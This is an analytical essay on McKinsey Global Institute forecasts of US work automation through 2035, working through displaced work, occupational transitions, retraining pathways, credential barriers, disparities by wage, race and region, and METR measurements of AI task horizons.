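Estrada reported the first figure. EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026) attributes the second to the same MGI report. "More than half" is a forecast of adoption, whereas Fortune (2025) described the 57 percent in the November 2025 report as technical potential.

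### What "automated" covers

How many office jobs would disappear if automation took over about 80 percent of their current hours depends on what an "automated" hour is.

Ramírez and colleagues define automation as the use of technology to perform activities that would otherwise need human effort. This definition does not cover what happens to the worker's time, so McKinsey divides automated hours into two kinds, which EconoTimes describes. In *displacement*, automation reduces the employer's need for labor. In *augmentation*, it makes workers more productive or gives them new activities, so they use the time they save for something else.

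Displacement is most likely where a task is standardized, easy to check, and does little harm if it goes wrong. McKinsey's example is answering a routine billing question. If software does this reliably, the company needs fewer people on the phones. Software might also work out a new medication dose for a patient, but a clinician would still have to check it because a mistake could be serious. The clinician could spend the time saved on other patients.

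McKinsey published the split between the two kinds in November 2026, in a study of economic mobility that builds on *Workforce in motion*. Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, reported that employers would no longer need between 36 and 41 percent of the automated hours, depending on the workers' racial group. For White workers, the largest group, the share was 37 percent. The national average should therefore be about 38 percent, which makes it possible to work backward from the 21 percent of hours that employers no longer need:

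21% / 38% = about 55% of current hours automated

This fits MGI's "more than half", so the headline figure must include both displaced and augmented hours. Only a little over a third of the automated hours reduce demand for labor. At that average rate, automating the 80 percent of office hours would cut demand for office labor by about 30 percent. The real cut is probably larger, because so much office work is standardized and easy to check, but it would still be far below 80 percent.

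The displaced share of 38 percent affects the rest of the forecast more than almost any other number in it. The 36 million displaced FTEs are 21 percent of about 170 million jobs. If MGI had still counted every automated hour as an hour of lost labor demand, as it did in 2017, it would have reported 55 percent of those jobs, or about 94 million displaced FTEs. If the displaced share were 48 percent instead of 38, displaced work would rise from 36 to 45 million FTEs, even though machines would do the same work. The number of people who need a new occupation could then be as high as 20 million, which is above MGI's range.

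The split between augmentation and displacement is hard to predict. MGI's criteria are sensible, but they depend on how good the technology is. A company keeps people to check a machine's work because mistakes are expensive or hard to spot. Once the machine makes fewer mistakes, or other software finds them, the company needs fewer checkers. Hours would then move from augmentation to displacement without machines taking over any new activity.

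The same software could also augment a job in one year and displace it in another, depending on the employer's situation. Estrada suggested that finance leaders look at whether their staff use the saved time to improve service and develop new ideas, or just spend less time on existing tasks. A firm with more customers than it can serve will probably put the saved time to use, but a firm in a recession may well just spend less time on the same tasks.

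### From 36 million displaced jobs to 11 million workers

Displaced work of 36 million FTEs leads to only 11 million changes of occupation because most of the lost demand comes back in the same occupation. Ramírez and colleagues wrote that much of the shift would happen within occupations, and subtraction gives its size:

36 million − 11 million = 25 million

The 41 million FTEs of new demand can be divided the same way. About 25 million replace lost work in the same occupation. The other 16 million are net growth in the expanding occupations, enough for the 11 million people who have to change occupations and another 5 million.

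| | Millions of FTEs |
|---|---|
| Displaced work | −36 |
| New demand in the same occupations | +25 |
| Net loss in shrinking occupations | −11 |
| Net growth in expanding occupations | +16 |
| Change in total jobs | +5 |

This is approximate because it treats workers and FTEs as the same thing and assumes that MGI did not subtract people about to retire. If MGI did subtract them, some of the 25 million would be retirements rather than new demand.

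Accounting is an example of both outcomes. Before electronic spreadsheets came on the market in the late 1970s, calculations that now take seconds could take an accounting clerk a day. Ramírez and colleagues note that clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accounting jobs did not. Because forecasts became cheap, clients wanted more of them and wanted someone to interpret them. In MGI's terms, accountants made up their lost hours in the same occupation, while the clerks had to change occupations.

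The work of the 25 million would change too. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of all workers could need some "reinvention", which they define as new tasks taking up more than 15 percent of a worker's time, or more than six hours of a 40-hour week. A paralegal might spend those hours checking contracts that software has drafted. About ten times as many people would have to learn new tasks as would have to change occupation.

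Employers have already begun to ask for different skills. According to Ramírez and colleagues, demand for AI fluency has grown 11-fold since 2022 and demand for adaptability fivefold. The growth in AI fluency started from a low base, because few employers can have asked for it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The growth in adaptability may partly reflect a fashion in how companies write job postings.

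### Where 41 million new jobs would come from

Ramírez and colleagues expect healthcare, construction and management to provide much of the growth. They describe several sources of demand:

- *The human economy.* An older and richer population would need more of the work that people do for one another, such as nursing. Much of it is hard to automate, and some of these jobs already face labor shortages.
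- *The physical economy.* The AI boom and the modernization of infrastructure would need builders and other workers, for example to put up data centers.
- *The tech economy.* The same boom would raise demand for people who develop and run the technology.
- *Jobs that do not exist yet.* Earlier technologies with such broad effects also created occupations that nobody had foreseen.

Aging is the most dependable of these sources, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2035 is already alive. The building boom is less certain. A data center needs many workers during construction but far fewer afterward, so these jobs last only as long as companies keep building.

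Jobs that do not exist yet are the most speculative part of the forecast. In 2017 MGI estimated how many people would work in new occupations but left them out of its demand totals. Ramírez and colleagues now list new occupations among the factors behind their estimates. New kinds of jobs have appeared in the past, but that does not show how many there will be by 2035 or whether a displaced clerk could do them.

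Richard Florida, an urbanist not involved in the research, also expects new kinds of service work. He told Gioino that displaced service workers would end up in wellness jobs, from fitness to dermatology, and that some of the old jobs would turn into much better-paid ones. His prediction is an informed guess, and it depends on enough customers having the money for these services.

### The net gain of 5 million jobs

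The report's most quoted result is that AI will create more jobs than it removes, and both Gioino and Catlin have it in their headlines. Critics object that MGI may have built this result into its model by taking the total number of jobs from official projections.

In 2023, MGI took its employment total for 2030 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It seems to have done something similar in 2026. In August 2025 the Bureau projected that US employment would grow by 5.2 million, or 3.1 percent, between 2024 and 2034. MGI's net gain for 2035 is about 5 million, or 2.9 percent of 170 million jobs. Two independent models could agree this closely by chance, but a shared total is more likely.

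Because the Bureau assumes full employment, its total depends largely on how many people will be old enough to work and want to, and much less on what AI can do. If MGI used this total, its estimate of new demand follows from its estimate of displaced work:

new demand = displaced work + 5 million

With 36 million displaced FTEs, the economy has to create 41 million, a net gain of 5 million. If machines displaced 50 million, it would have to create 55 million for the same net gain. As in 2023, the model would then be assuming that there will be enough jobs, so its result would not be evidence that there will be.

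This is a strong objection to the 5 million figure, but it does not make the forecast wrong. Ramírez and colleagues argue that by 2035 there will be more jobs than today but, because the population is aging, fewer workers. If so, employers would be short of workers, and some of the lost work would not leave anyone unemployed.

The net gain is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so it would be fragile even if MGI had estimated the 41 million independently. If new demand were 12 percent lower, the gain would be zero. If displaced work were also 10 percent higher, the economy would lose 3 to 4 million jobs.

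The count of 11 million depends less on total new demand than on how that demand is spread across occupations. If new demand were 36 million FTEs instead of 41 million, with every occupation's share unchanged, the part that replaces lost work in the same occupation would fall from 25 million to at least 22 million. At most about 14 million people would then have to change occupations, which is still within MGI's range of 6 to 16 million. Their job prospects would change more, because growth in other occupations would be just enough to employ them all, with no work left over for anyone else.

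Ramírez and colleagues caution readers about model outputs in a footnote to the estimate of 11 million career changes, but that caution matters at least as much for the net gain.

### 11 million changes of occupation and 770,000 moves a year

MGI also reported that an average of 770,000 workers a year would have to "cross occupational lines", 3.6 times the historical rate. Over ten years this comes to 7.7 million people, less than the 11 million career changes because it counts only moves between occupational groups. MGI uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 22 broad groups. A mail sorter who becomes a dispatcher, for example, changes occupation but stays in the office and administrative support group, while one who becomes a nursing assistant changes both.

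| Type of move | Moves per year |
|---|---|
| All changes of occupation, 2025–35 | 1.1 million |
| To a different occupational group, 2025–35 | 770,000 |
| To a different occupational group, 2019–22 | 788,000 |
| To a different occupational group, historical average | About 214,000 |

(The first and last rows come from dividing 11 million by ten and 770,000 by 3.6.)

About 70 percent of the people who change occupation would therefore have to enter a different field, while the rest could stay in their current one. Estrada blurred this distinction by writing that roughly 770,000 workers a year may need to change occupations. That would add up to 7.7 million over a decade, but the same article gives the total as 11 million.

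The new forecast of 1.1 million changes of occupation a year is lower than the 1.9 million a year that MGI's 2024 report counted before the pandemic, so the 3.6 does not mean that Americans would change occupation 3.6 times as often as they used to. The difference is that a much larger share of the people changing occupation would be leaving their field altogether.

During the pandemic, slightly more people made such moves each year than MGI now expects, and Gioino reported MGI's view that this did no lasting damage. This is encouraging evidence that the labor market can handle the pace for at least a few years. But many of those workers moved by choice, and Catlin said the pandemic surge lasted a year or two, whereas MGI now expects a similar pace for a decade.

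Ramírez and colleagues wrote that the change may require the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history. That claim is doubtful if it refers to moves between fields. The 770,000 moves a year would involve about 0.45 percent of the workforce, and farming's share of US employment fell at almost the same rate for 120 years. The claim is easier to defend if it includes the 70 percent of workers who would have to learn new tasks, but no comparable figure exists for the 19th century.

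Some press reports attributed all the moves to AI. Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, wrote that 11 million people may need to change jobs because of it. In MGI's model, other kinds of automation and wider economic trends also cause these moves. The word "displacement" in the title is also confusing, because MGI's figure for displaced work is 36 million.

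### Direct, winding and unpaved pathways

A job opening helps a displaced worker only if that worker can get it. MGI therefore examined *pathways*, or possible moves from one occupation to another. It rated each on four conditions:

1. *Demand.* The destination occupation needs more workers.
2. *Skill overlap.* The worker already has a large share of the skills that the new occupation requires.
3. *Pay.* The new job pays at least as much as the old one.
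4. *Credentials.* The worker can obtain any license or certificate that the law requires within a reasonable time.

The ratings and their results are as follows. The last column applies the percentages to 11 million workers.

| Pathway | What the worker faces | Share of workers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Little retraining and no loss of pay | 14% | 1.5 million |
| Winding | More new skills to learn, or a pay cut | 41% | 4.5 million |
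| Unpaved | Large skill gaps, lower pay or additional credentials | 45% | 5.0 million |

In *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, Neely (2026) took these percentages from a summary of MGI's research. Two of them match Ramírez and colleagues, who wrote that one worker in seven has a direct pathway and almost half face an unpaved one. Neely also wrote that a direct pathway takes less than six months of training and a winding one up to two years. That description leaves out workers whose pathway is winding because they would have to take a pay cut. The summary's title is also wrong that all 11 million would have to start over, because 1.5 million of them need almost no retraining.

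Three of Catlin's examples show how differently the conditions can combine.

| Move | Overlap with the new job | Pay | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | 58% | Much higher | Many employers want a degree and a professional certification |
| Packager to production fabrication | 52% | Higher | None |
| Dishwasher to home health aide | 20% | Little room to rise | A month of instruction; many employers prefer a longer course |

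An administrative assistant already plans, schedules, documents decisions and works with a project's stakeholders. These tasks make up about 58 percent of what a project manager does. The assistant would still have to learn forecasting, quality management, project scheduling methods and some business development. Catlin considers this manageable. The larger obstacle is that many job postings ask for both a bachelor's degree and a professional certification, which could take several years and cost thousands of dollars.

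The packager has a slightly smaller overlap but needs no credential. Lifting, checking quality and driving a forklift are also useful in a fabrication plant. The remaining skills are mostly practical, such as assembling parts, drilling and using particular machines, and an employer could teach much of this on the job.

The dishwasher is in the worst position, although the course to become a home health aide is short. Almost everything about looking after a patient would be new, including how to assess vital signs. The reward for retraining would also be small, because 92 percent of healthcare support jobs are in the two lowest of MGI's five pay groups. Home health aide is therefore not a good job to move into, even though demand for aides is growing.

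Ramírez and colleagues wrote that every transitioning worker has a route into growing work, but they counted unpaved pathways as routes. The four conditions don't account for where the jobs are. About 76 percent of growing jobs cannot be done from home, because they are in places such as hospitals and construction sites. An assistant in a town that is losing employers could therefore have a direct pathway but no opening within driving distance.

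### Credentials that employers prefer but the law does not require

Employers ask for a credential, such as a degree, license or certificate, for about 85 percent of growing jobs. Ramírez and colleagues call these credentials required, but the law doesn't require them for most of these jobs.

| Reason for the credential | Share of growing jobs |
|---|---|
| The law requires it | 38% |
| Employers prefer it | 47% |
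| No credential | 15% |

Legal requirements are most common where safety is at stake, as in nursing. The other 47 percent are hiring conventions. Catlin called these conventions nearly half of the credential problem, but 47 of 85 points is about 55 percent.

The pathway ratings may understate how hard some moves are, because the fourth condition covers only credentials that the law requires. An employer's preference for a degree could therefore keep a worker out without changing the pathway's rating. The assistant who wants to manage projects may meet this problem, since no law requires project managers to have a degree. According to MGI, such preferences can block an otherwise workable pathway, so fewer than 14 percent of workers may find the move as easy as "direct" suggests.

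Preferences are also easier to change than laws. Catlin gives the example of a company that lays off administrative staff in one division while another advertises for project coordinators. The company could drop the degree requirement, test applicants on practical tasks and train its own people through apprenticeships, which Catlin argues would cost less than hiring outsiders with the right credentials. States could remove unnecessary licensing rules and let people combine several short qualifications into a longer one.

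Employers have some reason for these preferences. Sorting several hundred applications by degree is quick, and a practical test takes time to design and mark. The worker shortage MGI predicts would probably change their habits more than any recommendation, because employers who cannot find graduates have to consider applicants without degrees.

Retraining also costs workers more than tuition. Catlin points out that someone with little saved, or with a child to look after, may sensibly turn down a move that would pay off over ten years because it begins with months without wages. For such a worker, a pathway that MGI rates as "winding" can be as impossible to follow as one it rates as "unpaved".

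### Low-paid workers

Lower-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid workers to need a new occupation, mainly because the shrinking and growing jobs are at opposite ends of the pay scale. If occupation changes were spread evenly across MGI's five pay groups, any two groups would account for 40 percent of them.

| | Two lowest pay groups | Two highest pay groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of declining employment | More than 70% | Less than 30% |
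| Share of growing employment | 40% or less | About 60% |

Most of the decline is in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. The new jobs would pay better on average, but a displaced cashier cannot simply become a manager. The higher pay would go mostly to people who already have the skills or are young enough to start out in a different career.

Low-paid workers would also have worse pathways. About 10 percent of the transitioning workers who earn less than $38,000 a year have a direct one, compared with almost 40 percent of those in the top pay group. The two disadvantages multiply. If the 7.6 compares the same two groups, low-paid workers would be about 11 times as likely to need a new occupation and have no direct pathway to one:

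7.6 × (90% / 60%) = 11.4

### Black, Latino and rural workers

The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, the firm's research group on economic opportunity, applied the forecasts to about 900 occupations in November 2026 and compared the results by race. It projected that Black and Latino workers would be about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need a new occupation by 2035. Automation would take over about the same share of every group's hours, but employers would respond differently.

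| Workers | Automated hours that are displaced | Change in total work hours, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 36% | +5.8% |
| White | 37% | +3.4% |
| Black | 40% | +2.1% |
| Latino | 41% | +1.4% |

Small differences in displacement can produce a gap of 20 percent because MGI counts only each occupation's net losses. Suppose machines take over 55 percent of the hours in each of two occupations, and new demand replaces 13 percent of each occupation's hours. If 37 percent of the automated hours are displaced in the first occupation, it loses about 20.4 percent of its hours and ends up 7.4 percent smaller. If 40 percent are displaced in the second, it loses 22 percent and ends up 9 percent smaller. The second occupation's displaced share of hours is only 8 percent higher, but the share of its workers who have to leave is about 22 percent higher.

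The difference in displacement probably depends more on the kind of task than on whether the work is physical. Black and Latino workers spend more of their time on standardized tasks that are easy to check, whether they do them with their hands or at a desk. They also do more physical work, which takes up 39 percent of Latino workers' hours and 35 percent of Black workers' hours, compared with 26 percent for White workers. But Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Gioino that displacement does not differ much between physical and cognitive work.

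A few shrinking occupations account for some of the gap. Demand for postal mail sorters and processors could fall by more than half by 2035, and Black workers hold 37 percent of those jobs, about three times their share of the workforce. Black workers are overrepresented in all six occupations with the steepest projected declines. Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand packer and packager jobs, 2.3 times their share of the workforce.

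The growth figures, like MGI's 2023 comparison, depend on the assumption that each group keeps its present mix of occupations. White workers are already 30 to 50 percent more likely than Black and Latino workers to be employed in the areas that McKinsey expects to attract the most investment over the next two decades, such as AI software, semiconductors and robotics.

Rural workers have a similar but smaller disadvantage. Physical tasks take up 34 percent of their hours, compared with 28 percent for urban workers, and they hold 28 percent of postal carrier and dishwasher jobs. EconoTimes noted that robots may spread more slowly than software because they need more capital and infrastructure. This could give rural workers more time, but a small-town dishwasher who has to change jobs will probably find fewer openings nearby than one in a city.

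## The estimates compared: hours, dates and displaced workers

Between 2017 and 2026, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) more than doubled the share of US work hours it expected machines to take over, but its figures for displaced work and occupational transitions fell slightly. The table below compares the estimates, with ranges in parentheses. A dash means MGI gave no headline figure. A dagger (†) marks a figure that measures something different from the other US figures in its column.

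| Report | Technical automation potential | Automation adoption | Displaced work (FTEs) | Occupational transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | US: 46% | World: 50% by 2055 (2035 to 2075) † | – | – |
| December 2017 | – | US: 23% by 2030 (up to a little over 40%) | US: 39 million by 2030 (up to 73 million) | US: 16 million, 2016–30 (up to 54 million) † |
| July 2019 | – | US: 23% by 2030 | US: about 23% of work by 2030 | – |
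| February 2021 | – | – | – | US: about 17 million by 2030 |
| June 2023 | World: 60–70% † | World: 50% by 2045 (2030 to 2060) † | – | – |
| July 2023 | US: 62% | US: 29.5% by 2030 (3.7% to 55.3%) | – | US: 11.8 million, 2022–30 |
| May 2024 | – | US: 30% by 2030, 48% by 2035 | – | US: 11.8 million, 2022–30 |
| November 2025 | US: 57% (early scenario 65%) † | US: 27% by 2030 | – | – |
| September 2026 | – | US: more than 50% by 2035 | US: 36 million by 2035 † | US: 11 million, 2025–35 (6 to 16 million) |

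Global figures are lower than US figures for the same year because low wages in many countries slow automation. The 57 percent figure comes from a late scenario, while the 62 percent figure is a midpoint. The 2017 estimate of 16 million transitions excludes moves within a broad occupational category. The 2026 estimate of 36 million FTEs uses a different rule to convert hours into jobs.

The ranges are also built differently. MGI's 2017 range for transitions ran from the midpoint scenario to the fastest, while the 2026 range extends to both sides of a base scenario. As a result, the 2017 range starts at 16 million, where the 2026 range ends.

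### When machines would do half of the work

MGI's date for this milestone worldwide was about 2055, then about 2045. Its latest date, some time before 2035, is for the United States only, so it does not show that the world forecast moved another ten years earlier. McKinsey has not published a newer world date.

MGI's other figures allow a rough estimate of the US date at each stage:

- *2017.* The midpoint for the world rose from 15 percent in 2030 to 50 percent in 2055, or 1.4 points a year. If the United States had continued at that pace from its 23 percent in 2030, it would have reached half in about 2049.
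- *2024.* Hazan and colleagues expected 48 percent by 2035, which puts the halfway point in about 2036.
- *2026.* A straight line from the 27 percent that Yee and colleagues forecast for 2030 to about 55 percent in 2035 crosses 50 percent in 2034.

The 2049 date is the least certain, because adoption follows a curve that high American wages would probably have made steeper. Still, the US date seems to have moved by more than a decade between 2017 and 2024 and by only about two years since. Most of the apparent jump from 2045 to 2035 comes from comparing a global date with one for a rich country.

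Each report also starts from the hours people work at the time, so later reports exclude activities that machines have taken over since the earlier ones. This makes the later forecasts look slightly lower than they would if measured against the 2016 hours. For example, if machines had taken over 5 percent of the 2016 hours by 2026 and then took over 55 percent of the rest, they would be doing about 57 percent of the original work.

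### Four reasons why the share of US hours rose

The US forecast rose by about 32 percentage points between December 2017 and September 2026. Four changes could have contributed: earlier predicted dates for what machines can do, faster assumed adoption by employers, a target year of 2035 instead of 2030, and a broader definition of "automated". The effect of the later target year can be separated fairly well from the effects of the other three changes using the published figures.

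| Step | Change (points) | Share of US hours |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 forecast for 2030 | | 23% |
| Updates other than generative AI, by July 2023 | −1.5 | 21.5% |
| Generative AI | +8 | 29.5% |
| Target year moved from 2030 to 2035 | +18.5 | 48% |
| Everything else, by September 2026 | +7 | about 55% |

The later target year accounts for well over half of the increase since 2017 and almost three-quarters of the increase since 2023. Most of the change from 30 percent in one report to "more than half" in the next comes from setting the target year five years later, though a reader could easily attribute it to better AI.

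The order of the steps affects the split slightly. Generative AI also speeds up automation between 2030 and 2035, so it accounts for some of the 18.5 points. How many is unknown, because MGI has not published a 2035 forecast that leaves generative AI out. The size of the last step is also uncertain, because the 55 percent is calculated from rounded figures. It could be anywhere from 53 to 57 percent, which would make the step five to nine points.

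The eight points from generative AI reflect both the earlier dates Ellingrud and colleagues used for machines' capabilities and their expectation that employers would adopt the new tools quickly.

Comparing adoption with technical potential suggests that the assumption about adoption speed mattered. Without generative AI, adoption in 2030 would equal 49 percent of the potential, close to the 50 percent in MGI's 2017 figures. Most of that potential had existed since at least 2016, so employers would have had 14 years to reach this level. Generative AI adds 18 percentage points of potential and eight points of adoption, so employers would adopt 44 percent of the added potential in only about seven years. If generative AI spread as slowly as older technology, it would add much less adoption by 2030. The comparison is imperfect because adoption in 2030 also includes technology that did not exist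 in 2023.

In November 2025 MGI lowered its forecast for 2030 to 27 percent of work hours and wrote that adoption of existing technology "may take decades". Ten months later it expected employers to automate more than half of current hours by 2035. If the 27 percent forecast still holds, the automated share would have to rise by about 28 percentage points in the five years after 2030, or 5.6 points a year, compared with 3.7 points a year in the 2024 forecast. MGI may have raised its 2030 forecast as well, since AI improved a good deal between the two reports.

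Office work probably explains part of the last seven points. In 2023 MGI expected machines to do 38 percent of office support by 2030. If that share had grown after 2030 at the same rate as the national share, it would have reached about 62 percent in 2035. Catlin now puts the 2035 share at 80 percent. Office support employed about one worker in eight in 2022, so the extra 18 points would add a little over two points to the national total. The calculation is rough because MGI has changed the boundaries of its occupational groups, but it fits a forecast in which software has improved faster than robots.

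In 2023 Ellingrud and colleagues assumed that automation replaces labor and brings no other gains in performance. Ramírez and colleagues define AI as software that might augment or replace what people can do, and adoption as putting it into real activities and workflows. An hour in which a person works with a machine could fit this broader description more easily.

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours a week drafting contracts, and with AI the drafting and checking take six. A narrow count of automated hours would include only the four saved. A wide count would include all ten, because software now produces the drafts, but six of those hours would have to be classed as augmentation. The wide count raises the automated share of work and lowers the share of automated hours that employers no longer need, which is the pattern in MGI's results.

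But the same pattern would appear if MGI had kept its old count of hours and changed only its view of what workers do with the time they save. Estrada reported that MGI expects AI in law and management mostly to help people do their jobs and to give them new duties such as checking its output, which concerns the use of saved time rather than how to count hours. The last step was also only about seven points, so a wider meaning could have added more than that only if something else, such as slower uptake, had lowered the forecast at the same time.

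### From one lost job per automated job to about two-fifths

MGI did change its rule for turning automated hours into displaced work. The McKinsey Global Institute's 2017 estimates imply a ratio of almost exactly one:

39 million / (23% × 170 million) = 1.0

For 2026, Ramírez and colleagues equate 11 million workers with about 7 percent of current employees, which implies about 157 million employees. Half of their hours is roughly 79 million FTEs, but the model removes only 36 million:

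36 million / (50% × 157 million) = 0.46

Both ratios are calculated from MGI's figures; MGI did not publish them. Rounding cannot explain the gap between them, because any value from 6.5 to 7.5 percent in place of the 7 percent would still put the 2026 ratio between 0.42 and 0.49. The true ratio is probably lower, since MGI's forecast is for more than half of hours. Using 55 percent of hours and the 170 million jobs behind MGI's other 2026 figures gives a ratio of about 0.38.

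Ellingrud and colleagues still used the one-for-one rule for their productivity estimates, so the new rule came in after July 2023.

It hides a large increase in displaced work. The next table applies both rules to the three forecasts, in millions of FTEs.

| | 2017 report, for 2030 | 2023 report, for 2030 | 2026 report, for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hours automated | 23% | 29.5% | about 55% |
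| Displaced work, old rule | 39 | 49 | 94 |
| Displaced work, new rule | 15 | 19 | 36 |
| MGI's headline figure | 39 | – | 36 |

Displaced work rises to about 2.4 times its 2017 level under either rule. MGI's headline figure falls by 3 million because MGI used the old rule in 2017 and the new one in 2026.

The 15 million figure for 2017 may be too low. Machines then mostly took over standardized work such as data processing, where employers are more likely to cut staff, so a careful estimate might have put the ratio well above 0.38. The increase would then be smaller, but displaced work would still have grown unless the 2017 ratio was above 0.9.

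The new rule is more realistic, but it adds a number that is hard to check. Under the old rule, readers who accepted MGI's forecast of hours could calculate the number of displaced jobs from it. The new rule also requires a judgment about what thousands of employers will do with the time saved, and no earlier MGI forecast shows how good that judgment is.

### Fewer transitions per year

The 2023 and 2026 totals of 11.8 and 11 million transitions look almost the same, but they cover different numbers of years.

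| Forecast | Hours automated per year (points) | All transitions per year | Moves to another category or group per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 (2016–30) | 1.6 | – | 1.1 million |
| July 2023 (2022–30) | 3.7 | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| September 2026 (2025–35) | 5.5 | 1.1 million | 770,000 |

Between the 2023 and 2026 forecasts, the projected yearly rate of automation rose by half, while the projected yearly number of transitions fell by a quarter. At the pace forecast in 2023, there would be almost 15 million transitions in the ten years to 2035. The number of transitions for each percentage point of hours automated fell from about 400,000 in the 2023 forecast to about 200,000 in 2026.

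Demand within occupations is the main reason. In the 2026 model, new work in the same occupation offsets about 25 million of the 36 million displaced FTEs. The conversion rule matters just as much, because it determines how much work needs replacing. Under the old rule, displaced work would be 94 million FTEs. If new work in the same occupation offset the same 69 percent of it, about 29 million people would have to change occupations, far above the top of MGI's range.

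MGI's fastest scenario from 2017 shows how much these assumptions can change the result. In that scenario, machines take over a little more than 40 percent of US hours, and 54 million workers have to change category. In the 2026 base scenario, machines take over about 55 percent of hours, but 11 million workers have to change occupation, even though this count includes moves within a category. The 2017 scenario combined a one-for-one rule with new demand that did not grow as automation sped up. Both forecasts depend on such assumptions as well as on the technology, and applying the 2017 rules to the 2026 hours would give a much higher estimate of displaced workers.

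*Retirements* can also reduce the number of people who have to change occupations. If an occupation with 100,000 workers shrinks by 20,000 over ten years while 15,000 of its workers retire, and employers leave those posts empty, only 5,000 people need other work. Ellingrud and colleagues subtracted retirements in this way for past moves between occupations. They divided the national number of retirements among occupations according to how many workers aged 65 and over each had. For 2022–30 they defined transitions as jobs in occupations with a net decline, without mentioning retirements. If MGI subtracts retirements from its new forecast, part of the fall since 2023 is due to a change in counting method.

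MGI's estimate fell from about 17 million transitions in the 2021 report to 11.8 million in the 2023 report, mostly because the later count starts in 2022 and leaves out moves that had already happened. The earlier figure included the pandemic years, in which MGI later counted 8.6 million moves.

McKinsey's *The upskilling imperative*, which includes survey results from the third quarter of 2024, states that roughly 10 percent of American workers may need to switch occupations by 2030. McKinsey was still using the 2021 report's figure after the 2023 report gave 7.5 percent. Both estimates run to 2030, so readers could mistake the difference for a change in forecast, but it comes mostly from the different starting years.

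The 2026 count leaves out changes of occupation between 2022 and 2025. At the pace MGI forecast in 2023, there would have been about 4.4 million of these. Adding them gives about 15 million changes between 2022 and 2035.

Slower growth in total employment should have raised the number of transitions, because fewer shrinking occupations would recover their losses. The 2023 forecast had about 6.7 million more jobs after eight years, and the 2026 forecast has about 5 million more after ten. The other changes must have more than offset this effect.

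All of these counts are far below the number of people who change occupation, because MGI counts only net losses. If 10,000 nurses become teachers and 10,000 teachers become nurses, the count is zero. McKinsey's survey found that 34 percent of employed respondents had switched jobs since March 2020, and that half of those had switched occupations. Among about 157 million workers, that would be some 27 million people in four and a half years, or 6 million a year. The survey could overstate the moves, since people may call a modest change of role a new occupation. But a labor market with millions of voluntary changes a year can probably absorb 1.1 million necessary ones more easily than the forecast alone suggests, at least where the openings suit the people who need them.

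### Moves between fields may not have become more common

The forecast number of moves to another occupational group appears to have fallen, from 1.1 million a year in the 2023 forecast to 770,000 in the 2026 one. MGI used 17 categories in 2023 and now uses 22 groups. Using more groups should increase the number of moves between them, so this change cannot explain the fall.

MGI probably counts these moves differently now. Gioino reported that about 788,000 workers a year moved to a different field between 2019 and 2022. In 2023, MGI counted 2.9 million changes of occupation a year over the same period. If both counts are right, only 27 percent of those changes were moves to a different field, whereas MGI expects the share to be about 70 percent over the next decade.

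One possible explanation is that MGI now adds up the net losses of whole groups. If office support loses 500,000 clerks and gains 200,000 other workers, the loss is 300,000 when counted by group but 500,000 when counted by occupation. In the 2023 forecast, the four shrinking categories lost 6.1 million jobs over eight years, or about 760,000 a year, almost the same as the 770,000 in the 2026 forecast.

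On this reading, MGI's forecast of how many people have to leave their field each year has hardly changed since 2023. The match could be a coincidence, since the groups differ. But it is a reason not to treat the difference between 1.1 million and 770,000 as evidence of an improvement, or the jump from 27 to 70 percent as a precise measure of how much harder future moves will be.

### Low-wage workers: 14 times and 7.6 times

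In 2023 MGI estimated that some low-wage workers were up to 14 times as likely as the highest earners to need a new occupation. In 2026 it put the figure for lower-wage workers at 7.6 times. The two estimates probably compare different groups, so the lower figure may not mean that the disadvantage shrank.

The figure of 14 comes from comparing only the second-lowest fifth of earners with the highest fifth. Gioino described the 7.6 figure as a comparison of "lower-wage" and "higher-wage" workers, which suggests wider groups. The 2023 results are detailed enough to show how much the choice of groups affects the figure.

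| Workers compared, using the 2023 forecast | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Second-lowest fifth and highest fifth | 14 |
| Lowest fifth and highest fifth | 10 |
| Two lowest fifths and highest fifth | 12 |
| Two lowest fifths and two highest fifths | 7 to 12 |
| Two lowest fifths and the other three | 6 |

The fourth row is a range because MGI did not report transitions separately for the two middle-to-upper fifths. The range assumes that the risk for the second-highest fifth lies between the risks for the fifths directly above and below it. The 2026 multiple of 7.6 falls within this range, so the same forecast could have produced both headline figures.

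A multiple of this kind is also sensitive to small changes in the highest-paid group. The 2023 figures imply that only about 390,000 people in the highest fifth would need a new occupation. If that number had been 200,000 higher, the multiple would have dropped from 14 to about 9 without any low-wage worker being safer. AI that takes over more well-paid work could have this effect, so part of the fall to 7.6 may be real and reflect a greater risk for workers such as lawyers and managers.

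## The forecasts against technology and employment up to late 2026

The earliest target year in the McKinsey Global Institute's (MGI) US forecasts is 2030, so nobody can yet say whether the totals are right. The totals depend on assumptions about what machines can do, how quickly employers use them and how that changes demand for labor, and there is already some evidence on all three.

### Progress in language and reasoning

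MGI's experts clearly underestimated how quickly machines would come to understand language. In 2017 they expected machines to match the median person's understanding in 2027 at the earliest, but McKinsey later put the date at 2023. The forecast for reasoning is harder to check, because no standard test compares machines with the median person. The best evidence, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is about the length of tasks that machines can complete.

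In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues introduced METR's 50 percent time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a programmer about an hour has a horizon of one hour.

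That was roughly the level of the best models in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At the start of the year, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. Progress has probably sped up, but the two rates are hard to compare exactly because the tasks changed.

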